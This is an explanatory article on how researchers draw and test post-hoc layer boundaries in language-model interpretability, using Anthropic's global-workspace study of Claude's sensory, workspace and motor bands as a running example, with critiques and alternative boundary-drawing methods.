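# Boundaries Drawn After Seeing the Data in Neural Network Interpretability, and How to Test Them

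## What a component boundary is and what it claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training sets a network's internal numbers automatically, so the people who build a large language model do not know in advance what its parts will do. Researchers have to find out afterwards by measurement and experiment. They usually start by dividing the network, for example by picking out a few parts that together complete one kind of sentence, or by sorting all the layers into early, middle and late. Each resulting unit is a *component*, whatever its size, and a *boundary* is the line that separates the parts in one component from those in another. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) sorts the layers of Anthropic's model Claude into sensory, workspace and motor regions.

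Researchers often draw component boundaries after looking at the measurements that the boundaries are meant to explain. Such a boundary can be anything from a naming convention to a discovery about how a whole class of models works, and a discovery needs much stronger evidence than a naming convention does.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers with the same structure. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer, this list encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, a single fixed matrix converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

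Each layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between positions: a head compares the current position with the others it can see, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of what it found there to the residual stream. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the list of numbers into a much longer one, passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

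$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token as it enters the model, and $h'_k$ is the stream after the attention heads of layer $k$ have written to it.

Because the layers' outputs are summed, whatever layer 3 adds is still available to layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. The equation has the same form for every layer, so it doesn't separate one group of layers from the next. If different groups of layers do different work, that difference lies in the trained weights.

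### Probes, ablation and patching

A part's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable at that layer. But a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which experimenters train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. Even a probe that passes this control may have found information that no later layer uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the same gap in neuroscience, where experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system,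 but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

Researchers test what a model uses by changing its activations. In ablation, they overwrite a component's activations with zeros or an average and see which behaviour suffers. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the clean prompt might be "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" and the corrupted prompt the same question about the Colosseum. If copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run brings back the answer "Paris", that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the clean run loses "Paris", and so whether the original activation was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two directions are not symmetric, so reporting only one leaves either sufficiency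 or necessity untested.

Interventions can also mislead. After researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly make up for the loss, as Hu and colleagues note, so a small effect does not prove that the heads play a small role. A pasted activation may also be inconsistent with its new context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises combining patching with ablation, held-out prompts, and control patches of unrelated states. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers credit with one task. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

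### Architectural and functional boundaries

An architectural boundary is one that the network's designers chose, such as the end of layer 12. Anyone can read it off the code, and no experimental result counts for or against it. A functional boundary is one that a researcher infers from what the parts do, as when someone concludes that the layers up to 12 work out the grammar of a sentence and the later ones use it. The two are easy to confuse because a functional boundary between *bands* (runs of adjacent layers that a researcher treats as single components) has to fall on the edge of some layer. Where layer 12 ends is a fact of the architecture, but the claim that two kinds of work are separated there, rather than at the edge of layer 9 or layer 15, is an inference.

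*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the parts designers build into a network, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, cannot also serve as the units for explaining how it works. Single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Some representations seem to spread over multiple layers, while experiments that edit individual layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit to match the network's real divisions.

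A network might also have no natural component boundaries. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, tested this possibility in classifiers. They split a trained classifier into smaller components and recombined the components' outputs. The recombined model had to agree with the original on inputs where the original's answer was close to flipping, because two models can have similar overall accuracy and still disagree on those inputs. The components also had to differ substantially from one another. Language transformers largely passed, but vision models often failed. The result covers only classifiers and one method of splitting them, so it doesn't show whether bands of layers in a chatbot are separate components, but it is a reason to test whether a given model can be divided rather than assume that it can.

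Interpretability researchers need boundaries whatever their starting point. Mechanistic researchers look for the parts of a network that compute something. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the first phase of this work as finding the smallest subset of the network responsible for a behaviour, and the second as explaining the parts. The standard example is the induction circuit. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head writes information about each token into the position after it, and a second head, one layer up, uses that information to find what followed B the last time. Calling these two heads a circuit draws a boundary that includes them and excludes every other head.

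Functional work asks what role a region plays, and it depends even more clearly on a boundary. Researchers must specify which layers are the middle ones before they can say what the middle layers do. Starting from the role still requires a boundary. Sharkey and colleagues describe a style of research that begins with a human concept and looks for the parts that correspond to it. If the search succeeds, it includes some parts and excludes the rest.

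A researcher who proposes a band of layers also has to show that it holds across different inputs, which is not required of a circuit traced for a single prompt. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, separates "anatomical" interpretability, which looks for structures that work the same way over different inputs, from "physiological" interpretability, which follows the flow of information through one particular run. A band is anatomical because its author draws the same boundaries for poems, computer code and arithmetic. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis too, since researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results.

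### Boundaries that come after the data

A *post-hoc boundary* is one that a researcher chooses after inspecting the same data used to support it. The term describes the order of events and doesn't imply wrongdoing, since most good hypotheses start with somebody noticing something.

Other sciences distinguish exploratory analysis, which uses data to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory analysis, which tests predictions stated beforehand. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, written for psychologists, treats both as important to science and objects only when researchers blur them. *Preregistration of exploratory research* is blunter about biomedical papers that discover and confirm an effect in the same experiment, arguing that the same data cannot both generate a hypothesis and test it. Statisticians call this mistake circular analysis. Researchers can make this mistake in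 good faith, because hindsight bias alone can make a finding feel like something they had expected all along, as *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out.

In an exploratory analysis, a researcher measures some quantity at every layer, plots it against depth to get a *layer profile*, sees a bend at layer 12, and proposes a boundary there. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher first writes down the proposed boundary at layer 12, the measure, and the result that would count against the boundary, then tests it on data that wasn't used to choose it.

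*Before the Choice* (2026), an interpretability study of representations that language models form ahead of a choice, kept its planned test separate from a hypothesis formed later. The researchers froze their predictors and thresholds and ran the main test once, on 293 pairs of examples from a locked test set. Three of the contrasts failed, and they recorded the verdict as not met. Later work on development data gave them a more precise hypothesis about how chosen and unchosen options differ, but they still called it post hoc and said that testing it would take a new study with a fresh test set.

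*A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* observes that people often equate two distinctions, whether the hypothesis came before the data and whether the analysis was planned. This is a mistake for boundaries, because a researcher can plan every step, including the formula that will pick the sharpest bend in the curve, without knowing where the bend will fall. The analysis is then planned, but the location is exploratory. A single label is too crude to show this, so readers need to know how the boundary was found. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) covers similar information: how many versions of a prompt the experimenters tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. For a layer boundary, researchers would report how many quantities they plotted before finding one that bent.

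### Four claims that one boundary can carry

Imagine a model with 32 layers. A team trains a probe for sentiment at each layer and finds that accuracy hovers around 60 per cent up to layer 12 and around 85 per cent from layer 13 onwards. They split the model at layer 12. In the paper that follows, they might use the split to say any of these things, in rising order of strength:

1. A convenient label: "We call layers 1 to 12 the early layers."
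2. A real discontinuity in one measurement: "Sentiment becomes much easier to decode between layers 12 and 13."
3. A unit that does a distinct job in this model: "Layers 1 to 12 assemble the meaning of the sentence, and layers 13 to 32 use it to prepare a reply."
4. A pattern of the architecture: "Transformers assemble meaning in the first three eighths of their depth."

The label commits the team to almost nothing. It can be unhelpful but not false, and they could move it to layer 10 without retracting a result. There is a respectable case for claiming no more than this, provided the label is useful. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one, and on this view researchers should judge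 a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Whether the split at layer 12 helps anyone predict or control the model is an empirical question, so a team that says it does is making a claim that could be false.

By citing the discontinuity, the team claims that accuracy changes more abruptly at layer 12 than elsewhere, and that it would do so again on fresh sentences and with a newly trained probe. This claim is about the probe as well as the network. A linear probe can only find information in a simple format, so the jump might mark the layer where the model reformats sentiment rather than the layer where it works sentiment out. The choice of scale can also create a step. Suppose the log-odds that the model gives to the right one of two answers rise by the same amount at every layer, from −4 at layer 8 to +4 at layer 16. Converted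 to probabilities, these values rise from 2 to 12 per cent by layer 10, then to 88 per cent by layer 14 and 98 per cent by layer 16. Most people would draw the boundary at layer 12, although nothing special happens there. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns of this effect in patching plots and recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities.

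The claim that the component does a distinct job is a *structural claim*, meaning that the division belongs to the network itself and not only to somebody's description of it. If the claim is true, skipping layer 5 and skipping layer 11 should do similar kinds of damage, skipping layer 14 should do a different kind, and the change should come at layer 12. If skipping layer 11 does the same harm as skipping layer 14, that is evidence against the claim, however sharp the probe curve is. Showing that layers 1 to 12 matter would not be enough, since ablating almost any large part of a model damages something. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which such an experiment establishes, from causal role, which requires an experiment whose outcome would differ if the component were doing some other job. Even if the predictions hold for a boundary at layer 12, a boundary at layer 9 might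 do as well. Similarly, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that finding one circuit, a subset of the network whose alteration changes a behaviour, does not show that it is the only such subset.

Authors easily go from claiming a discontinuity to claiming a distinct job, often by changing a single verb. For example, a probe can show that sentiment is decodable from layer 13, but writing that "layer 13 computes sentiment" asserts a mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that can be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supported. The figure is rough because language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately, and it varies between 47 and 54 per cent depending on how one counts conventional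 phrases such as "the circuit". It also measures only wording, not whether the findings were right. Still, a reader who sees a boundary in an abstract should probably check which of the two claims the experiments tested.

An *architecture-level pattern* is a structural claim about a class of models, so a team that claims one is committed to finding the same division in *comparable models*, those similar enough that the claim should hold in each if it is true of the architecture. The team also has to say what "the same" means when depths differ. Twelve layers out of 32 is a *relative depth* of 0.375, which puts the boundary at layer 18 in a 48-layer model. Perhaps they mean only that meaning comes before reply, wherever the changeover falls. That claim is weaker but has better precedents. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the idea that separately trained models learn similar algorithms,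 and less for the idea that their internal representations converge. Even if probe accuracy jumped at the same relative depth in twenty models, that would establish a regularity in probe accuracy without showing what the layers on each side are doing.

However thoroughly the team examines its own model, that model is only one case in support of a claim about a class of models. The team also needs to define which models the class includes. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines whether the workspace band survives in transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, a question that makes sense only once someone has specified whether the claim covers standard transformers or all transformers.

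## A running example: the sensory, workspace and motor layers of Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and fifteen colleagues at Anthropic, divides the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands: sensory (roughly the first third), workspace (the long middle stretch) and motor (the last few layers). The names come from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised systems that run in parallel and outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that the other systems can read. Gurnee and his colleagues looked for something that plays a similar role in a language model. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

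They describe their method closely enough for a reader to follow how each boundary came about, and they list many of its weaknesses themselves.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Every claim the team makes about where the bands begin and end starts from an instrument called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), explains the reasoning behind it. People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the team looked for activity that makes Claude more likely to say a particular word at some point, even if not immediately.

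Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and later ones. If the change is small enough, the effect is roughly proportional to it. The Jacobian is the table of these ratios. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the $i$-th number in the final residual stream changes per unit change in the $j$-th number at layer $\ell$.

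A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention something with whatever the model is doing with it on that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, the authors average over positions and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

$$(J_\ell)_{ij} = \underset{p,\; t,\; s \ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial z_{s,i}}{\partial h_{\ell,t,j}}$$

Here $z_s$ is the final residual stream at position $s$, and the mean runs over all prompts $p$, all positions $t$, and, for each $t$, that position and every later one. This gives one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and treat the product as if it were the final residual stream. They rescale it, apply the matrix $W_U$ that normally produces the model's scores for the next token, and turn the scores into probabilities:

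$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high at intermediate layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

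An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ to the activation directly, which amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the J-lens still produces sensible words where the logit lens produces mostly noise.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, the residual stream direction for one token. The J-space at a layer is the set of points formed by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The limit is essential because there are more tokens than dimensions and the vectors together typically span the entire residual stream, so the J-space would otherwise exclude very little. With the limit, the J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance.

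Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, thinks the lens is a useful approximation to a model's working memory but doesn't consider it canonical. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he expects it to miss concepts that have no single-token name and to produce some false positives.

### What L38 and L92 mean

The J-space exists at every layer by definition, but the paper reports that it behaves like a workspace only from about L38 to about L92. The paper gives results for 25 evenly spaced layers and relabels them from 0 to 100, so L38 means 38 per cent of the way through the model.

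The 25 sampled layers are spaced a little over four units apart on that scale. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary based on drafts of the paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) use the raw positions instead, writing L9–13 and L18–22 for the bands that the published paper calls L38–54 and L75–92. By this count, the sensory region contains nine sampled layers, the workspace fourteen, and the motor region two (L96 and L100 on the published scale).

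Anthropic has not disclosed how many layers Sonnet 4.5 has, so outsiders cannot convert L38 into a real layer number. In a 72-layer model, neighbouring samples would be three layers apart and L38 would be layer 27. Whatever the true depth, the data can only place the start of the workspace somewhere between L33 and L38.

### Blocks in the similarity matrix

The first comparison between layers used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers arrange the same items, here the J-lens vectors, in the same way relative to one another. The score rises if "orange" is close to "lemon" and far from "Tuesday" at both layers, even if the vectors point in entirely different directions from one layer to the other.

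To compute the linear version, let $V_\ell$ be the matrix whose rows are the J-lens vectors at layer $\ell$, after subtracting their average. Then $K_\ell = V_\ell V_\ell^{T}$ contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, and for two layers $\ell$ and $m$

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\ell, m) = \frac{\langle K_\ell, K_m\rangle_F}{\lVert K_\ell\rVert_F\,\lVert K_m\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert V_m^{T} V_\ell\rVert_F^2}{\lVert V_\ell^{T}V_\ell\rVert_F\,\lVert V_m^{T}V_m\rVert_F}$$

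The subscript $F$ means that we treat each matrix as a long list of numbers when taking products and lengths. A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the words identically, up to overall scale. Rotating all the vectors of one layer together does not change the score, as *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) points out for the activations of residual networks.

In a vocabulary of three words, one layer might place "orange" and "lemon" at 1 and "Tuesday" at −2 along some direction. A second layer with the same values along a different direction has a CKA of 1 with the first. A third layer places "orange" and "Tuesday" at 1 and "lemon" at −2. Its CKA with the first is 9/36, or 0.25, because it groups "orange" with "Tuesday" rather than with "lemon".

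Plotting the score for every pair of layers gives a square grid. For Sonnet 4.5, the grid has three blocks of high similarity along the diagonal: an early one covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle one, and a small late one. The paper then argues by elimination that if anything behaves like a workspace, it should be in the middle block. J-lens vectors at the final layer must encode the next token, and those at the first layer can't mean much, since the residual stream there contains little more than the current token.

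The blocks are evidence that the arrangement of the J-lens vectors is fairly stable within each band and changes between bands. The names "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" imply that each band has a distinct job, which the grid can't show.

### Four layer profiles

To describe the transitions, the authors computed four further quantities at each layer.

Next-token accuracy is how often the model's top prediction for the next token appears among the lens's top few words. Excess kurtosis measures how much more extreme the largest values in a set are than those of a bell curve, which scores zero. It is high when a few words score far above the rest, and close to zero when the scores look like random noise.

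Autocorrelation measures how often the lens's top word at one position is still its top word a few positions later, compared with how often this happens after the positions are shuffled. A high value suggests a topic that persists as the text continues. Effective dimension is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance among the J-lens vectors. If it is small, the vectors for all the words vary mostly along a few directions.

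| Layer profile | Before about L38 | From about L38 to L92 | After about L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero for most of the range | Small step up, then a slow rise | Steep jump |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Rises from the start of the band | Falls |
| Autocorrelation | Near the shuffled level | Sharp rise, then a peak across the middle | Falls back towards the shuffled level |
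| Effective dimension | Small | Sharp rise at the start | Second, smaller rise |

The paper places the start of the workspace at the rise in kurtosis, on the grounds that the J-space carries essentially no meaningful content before that point. Autocorrelation and effective dimension also rise sharply at about the same layer. The paper places the end of the workspace mainly by the late jump in next-token accuracy, arguing that after this jump the J-lens vectors drive the coming output and no longer serve as intermediate results for other computations.

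The start of the workspace is better supported as a discontinuity than the end, because several curves stop being flat at about the same depth. The accuracy curve has no flat stretch before L92. It climbs slowly through the whole workspace and then faster, so marking the end requires choosing how steep the curve must be. The paper gives both numbers as approximate and introduces them without a threshold or formula that would favour L92 over L88.

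### The authors' own caveats

Gurnee and colleagues add that the transition is more gradual in some models, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the large ones. They also warn that sampling only some of the layers makes the transition look sharper than it is, since a change spread over the skipped layers looks like a single step. Nanda raises the same point about a different figure, in which the intermediate results of a sum appear one after another at increasing depth, but he still finds the order convincing.

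A more serious caveat is that all of these measurements come from the lens. The early layers might contain nothing the model could put into words, or they might contain such content in a form the lens misses, because $J_\ell$ relates each layer to the end of the model and the early layers are furthest from it. The authors say that the CKA blocks fit both explanations. *An exploration of the J-lens*, an unfinished study of Google's Gemma-4-31B, finds the same three blocks but attributes the similarity of the early layers to the choice of metric, which is closer to the second explanation.

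The agreement between the profiles is also less impressive because they share an origin. If the J-lens vectors of the early layers occupy only a few directions, as the effective dimension indicates, the lens can hardly distinguish one word from another in those layers. Kurtosis and accuracy would then be low for the same reason, so the curves for effective dimension, kurtosis and accuracy might all reflect a single property of $J_\ell$.

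The paper found that its qualitative results held up across several variants of the lens. But it scored the variants on how well each one recovered known intermediate words and how strongly its vectors affected the output. Those scores don't show whether the boundaries at L38 and L92 would move under a different variant.

The paper's limitations include a paragraph on the late boundary. The authors write that they identified it from statistics of the J-lens vectors, that this judgement was "somewhat post-hoc", and that they have no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from a motor one. They add that the model's next-token predictions sometimes appear in the J-space well before L92.

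The boundary at L38, where the workspace starts, is also post-hoc, since the authors read it off the same curves. But they followed it up with evidence for this boundary that doesn't depend on the lens. In one experiment, they fed the model blends of two country names and found that its activations settled on one or the other from about L38. Dehaene and Naccache list this experiment among the analyses that the authors added after the two had written the first draft of their commentary. Using only the model's weights, the authors also found a small bump near L38 in how strongly the output directions of MLP neurons connect to the attention heads of the next layer.

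The end has a further problem because the lens guarantees some kind of late transition. As $\ell$ approaches the end of the model, less computation remains for $J_\ell$ to summarise, and the matrix approaches the identity. The J-lens then turns into the logit lens and reads out the model's next-token prediction. Any transformer would show this at some depth, whether or not it had a workspace. The data can only show how early and how abrupt the change is, and the two sampled layers after L92 give little evidence of how abrupt it is.

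Nanda thinks the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions about the lens, but warns that it is easy to read too much into this kind of post-hoc analysis.

### How later experiments use the band

Much of the rest of the paper takes the boundaries as given. In one experiment, models narrated their stream of consciousness while the ten most active J-lens vectors were removed at each position, but only in layers L38–54, which the paper describes as the first third of the workspace. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a more mechanical and detached style. Language-model graders found much less experiential language in its answers and in those of two larger models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Disturbances of the same size in other directions had little effect.

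The lower edge of that range comes from the layer profiles, but the upper edge does not. The paper mentions that removing vectors in later layers tended to make the answers incoherent. The smaller Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed at all.

The band also affects some of the paper's numbers. To estimate how much the J-space can hold, the authors had the model read lists of 80 unrelated words and counted a word as present if it ranked among the lens's top 25 at any layer from L38 to L92. About six of the words read so far were present at a time, compared with only one or two at L79 alone. The authors conclude that different layers can hold different concepts, which may well be right, but the estimate of six also depends partly on how wide they made the band, and a narrower band would have given a lower estimate.

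In another case, the band determined where the authors searched for attention heads that specialise in relaying J-space content between positions. They kept the top 1 per cent of the heads in workspace layers. When they injected a concept into the model's activations, disabling those heads reduced the rate at which the model reported it from 54 to 9 per cent. Disabling random heads from the same layers caused no such drop. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter for report, but because the search covered only workspace layers, it can't show that such heads are rarer elsewhere.

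The start of the band varies less across the paper than the end. The paper takes the median over L38–79 to test whether the J-space reflects a model's decision to repeat or switch an earlier choice, and the average over L38–83 to look for signs that a model objects to an answer written on its behalf. There may be good reasons to stop before L92, such as keeping the coming output out of the readings. If so, the paper is already treating the layers just below L92 as partly motor.

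None of these experiments depends on the boundaries being exactly at L38 and L92. Removing J-lens vectors from L38–54 shows that something in those layers matters for the style of the answers. Showing that the effect begins at L38 would require moving the same five-layer window towards the input and finding that the effect disappears.

### Hoel's objection to the late boundary

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who works on theories of consciousness, argues that much depends on the late boundary. His essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, starts from the formula for the J-lens. The formula is an averaged Jacobian, which measures how much a small change inside the model changes its later output. Hoel concludes that the J-lens measures reportability, averaged over many contexts.

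He considers a theory that equates consciousness with reportability trivial, because nothing could count against it. The theory would predict what a system is conscious of from what it can report, and experimenters would check the prediction against its reports. For the workspace to be a substantial idea, it must therefore differ in some way from the set of things the model can report.

Hoel anticipates the reply that if the workspace were nothing but reportability, it should include the last layers, which are closest to the output, but Anthropic's workspace leaves them out. He answers that they are missing only because Anthropic imposed a criterion that excludes readouts that mostly match the coming output. The J-lens vectors are still there after L92. Hoel then quotes the description of this boundary as "somewhat post-hoc" and takes it as an admission that the difference between this theory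 and a trivial one depends on a judgement made after the fact.

He is more respectful of the CKA blocks and counts them among the most important results in the paper. The Jacobian is calculated separately for each layer, so he sees no cohesive workspace built into the measurement. But he objects that an outside analysis of open-source models, which he calls early, did not show the same sharp blocks.

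Hoel is right that the paper's criterion puts the last layers outside the workspace, and the paper concedes that this criterion doesn't yet have a principled justification. But the objection assumes that only this exclusion separates the workspace from reportability. The paper's best reply comes from an experiment that doesn't use the late boundary, in which the J-lens vector for a word had an effect other than making the model say that word.

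One experiment used sentences that hint at an answer but never state it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and an ascent of a "famous iron tower". The model was told to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for the implied answer, here France, from L75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as one would expect if the vector simply made the model more likely to say the word. Removing it from L38–54 left the model about as good at naming France as before, but it failed about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. The result covers 63 items, and removing the vector for a different concept from the same category, at equal strength, had a significantly smaller effect.

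If the earlier representation were only a tendency to say "France", removing it should not make the model say "France" more often. The model apparently uses the representation to work out which word to avoid. Hoel argues that most of the paper's findings have a deflationary reading, because reasoning and generalisation naturally accompany anything a system can report. That reading fits the spider example, where later layers use a representation that the model could also have put into words. It is harder to apply to the avoidance result, where removing the representation makes the model say the word more often.

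The same experiment fits poorly with the boundary at L92, though. The paper interprets layers L75 to L92 as carrying the intention to output a word, which is close to what it means by "motor". On this task, then, the change from using a concept to preparing to say it seems to come between L54 and L75, well inside the workspace. The experiment tested only two ranges of layers, so the change might instead be gradual.

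Other results do support some kind of handover near the end. In one experiment, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers, then switched in the final layers to "edly", the rest of the word being copied. A test on Opus 4.5 that didn't use the lens also suggests a handover. The model was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and its internal values were altered using average differences between activations. Altering the first intermediate result, 21, changed the answer at around L71, and altering the second, 42, did so at around L79. Altering the final value, 49, worked only in the last few layers. This is only one calculation, and the answer to a sum would be expected to come last, but intermediate results still affected the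 answer nearly four fifths of the way through the model.

If motor and workspace representations overlap in depth, a single cut-off layer is the wrong kind of definition. An appendix to the paper instead sorts representations by what they do. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, and classes a feature as motor if, when it is most active, the actual next token is among its ten strongest lens words more than 10 per cent of the time. The 10 per cent threshold is also open to dispute, but the rule allows motor and other features at the same layer, which fits the paper's remark that next-token predictions sometimes show up before L92. The late boundary could then be found by counting, as the depth at which motor features begin to outnumber the other features in the J-space.

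## Ways of drawing a boundary

Gurnee and colleagues chose the boundaries L38 and L92 by looking at curves, and someone else looking at the same curves might have chosen L33 and L88. Other researchers have used rules that anyone can rerun on the same data. Each method below relies less on visual judgment than the one before it, but all of them still require choices that can't be made from the data alone, such as what to measure and how many parts to look for.

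### Reading a plot

In the simplest method, a researcher looks at layer profiles or a similarity grid and puts a boundary where the picture seems to change. There is no formula, so the researcher is free to choose the quantities, the scale of the axes, the number of parts and how large a change has to be to count as a boundary.

The best-known division of this kind is the four "stages of inference" proposed by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They first tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, by either deleting a single layer, so that the residual stream passed by unchanged, or swapping two neighbouring layers. The models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping did less harm than deleting. But deleting or moving the first layer made the models spread their probability thinly over many tokens.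 Swapping the last two layers was about as damaging in Pythia, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

These experiments separate the ends of the network from the middle, but the middle layers are all robust, so dividing them required other layer profiles. One was the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens, which is highest in the early layers. Another was the distance between the logit lens's prediction at each layer and the model's final prediction. Two more were the numbers of "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, and "suppression neurons", which lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, peak at about 85 per cent of depth and thin out from about 90 per cent. Suppression neurons are densest in the last few layers.

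Based on these profiles, the paper proposes four successive stages. In detokenization, the model merges neighbouring tokens into words and names. In feature engineering, it builds up a description of the context but makes little progress towards predicting the next token. In prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway through the model, many neurons jointly promote plausible next tokens. In residual sharpening, the last layers remove leftover features and adjust the model's confidence.

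Judging by eye lets researchers combine several kinds of evidence that no single formula covers, but the resulting boundaries are hard to locate exactly. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as "fuzzy", say that several stages can run at once, and note that the stages are averages over many tokens. They give no layer number for the end of detokenization. Their scheme is mainly a claim about the order of the stages, so someone who puts the end of detokenization at layer 3 and someone who puts it at layer 6 could both accept it.

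Some plots show a clear boundary. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) measured the CKA similarity between the layers of a 12-layer language model. The similarity averaged 0.81 within layers 1 to 5, 0.998 within layers 6 to 12, and only 0.06 between the two groups, so almost any method would place the boundary after layer 5. By contrast, *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026) examined three kinds of 12-layer network that classify particle jets, each trained three times. Similarity declined gradually with depth in all of them, and the paper reported no sharp reorganisation at any layer.

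Researchers can also read too much into real blocks. *CAST* (2025) found three blocks in a language model's CKA grid and took them as confirmation that the three phases perform fundamentally different computations. As with Claude's grid, the blocks alone can't show that.

Boundaries chosen by eye sometimes fall at round numbers. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) divides three models into phases at one quarter and three quarters of their depth, using a layer-by-layer cosine similarity. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.) In GPT-2, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first phase and 0.70 to 0.85 in the second. With random embeddings it stayed above 0.92 at every layer, so the low early values result from training. But this control doesn't show that a quarter of the depth is a better boundary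 than a fifth or a third.

### Thresholds and bends

A threshold rule assigns a layer to a band if some quantity $s_\ell$ exceeds a fixed value $\beta$:

$$\text{band} = \{\ell : s_\ell > \beta\}$$

The boundaries fall where the profile crosses $\beta$. The researcher chooses the quantity, the value of $\beta$ and what to do if the profile crosses it more than once. (Researchers who trace circuits make a similar choice when they decide how large an effect a part must have to be included.) Once these choices are fixed, anyone can apply the rule to a new model, though it may produce no band.

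Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, used a threshold to draw some of their boundaries. To decide which layers to train further for a given task, they divided a model into conceptualization layers, which turn text into abstract representations; reasoning layers; and textualization layers, which turn the result back into text. They split the reasoning layers into active and idle ones, calling a layer idle if the cosine similarity between its output and its neighbour's exceeded 0.94. They chose that value after seeing the similarity level off at about 0.95. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the idle layers begin after layer 20 or 22, depending on the dataset, and end after layer 30.

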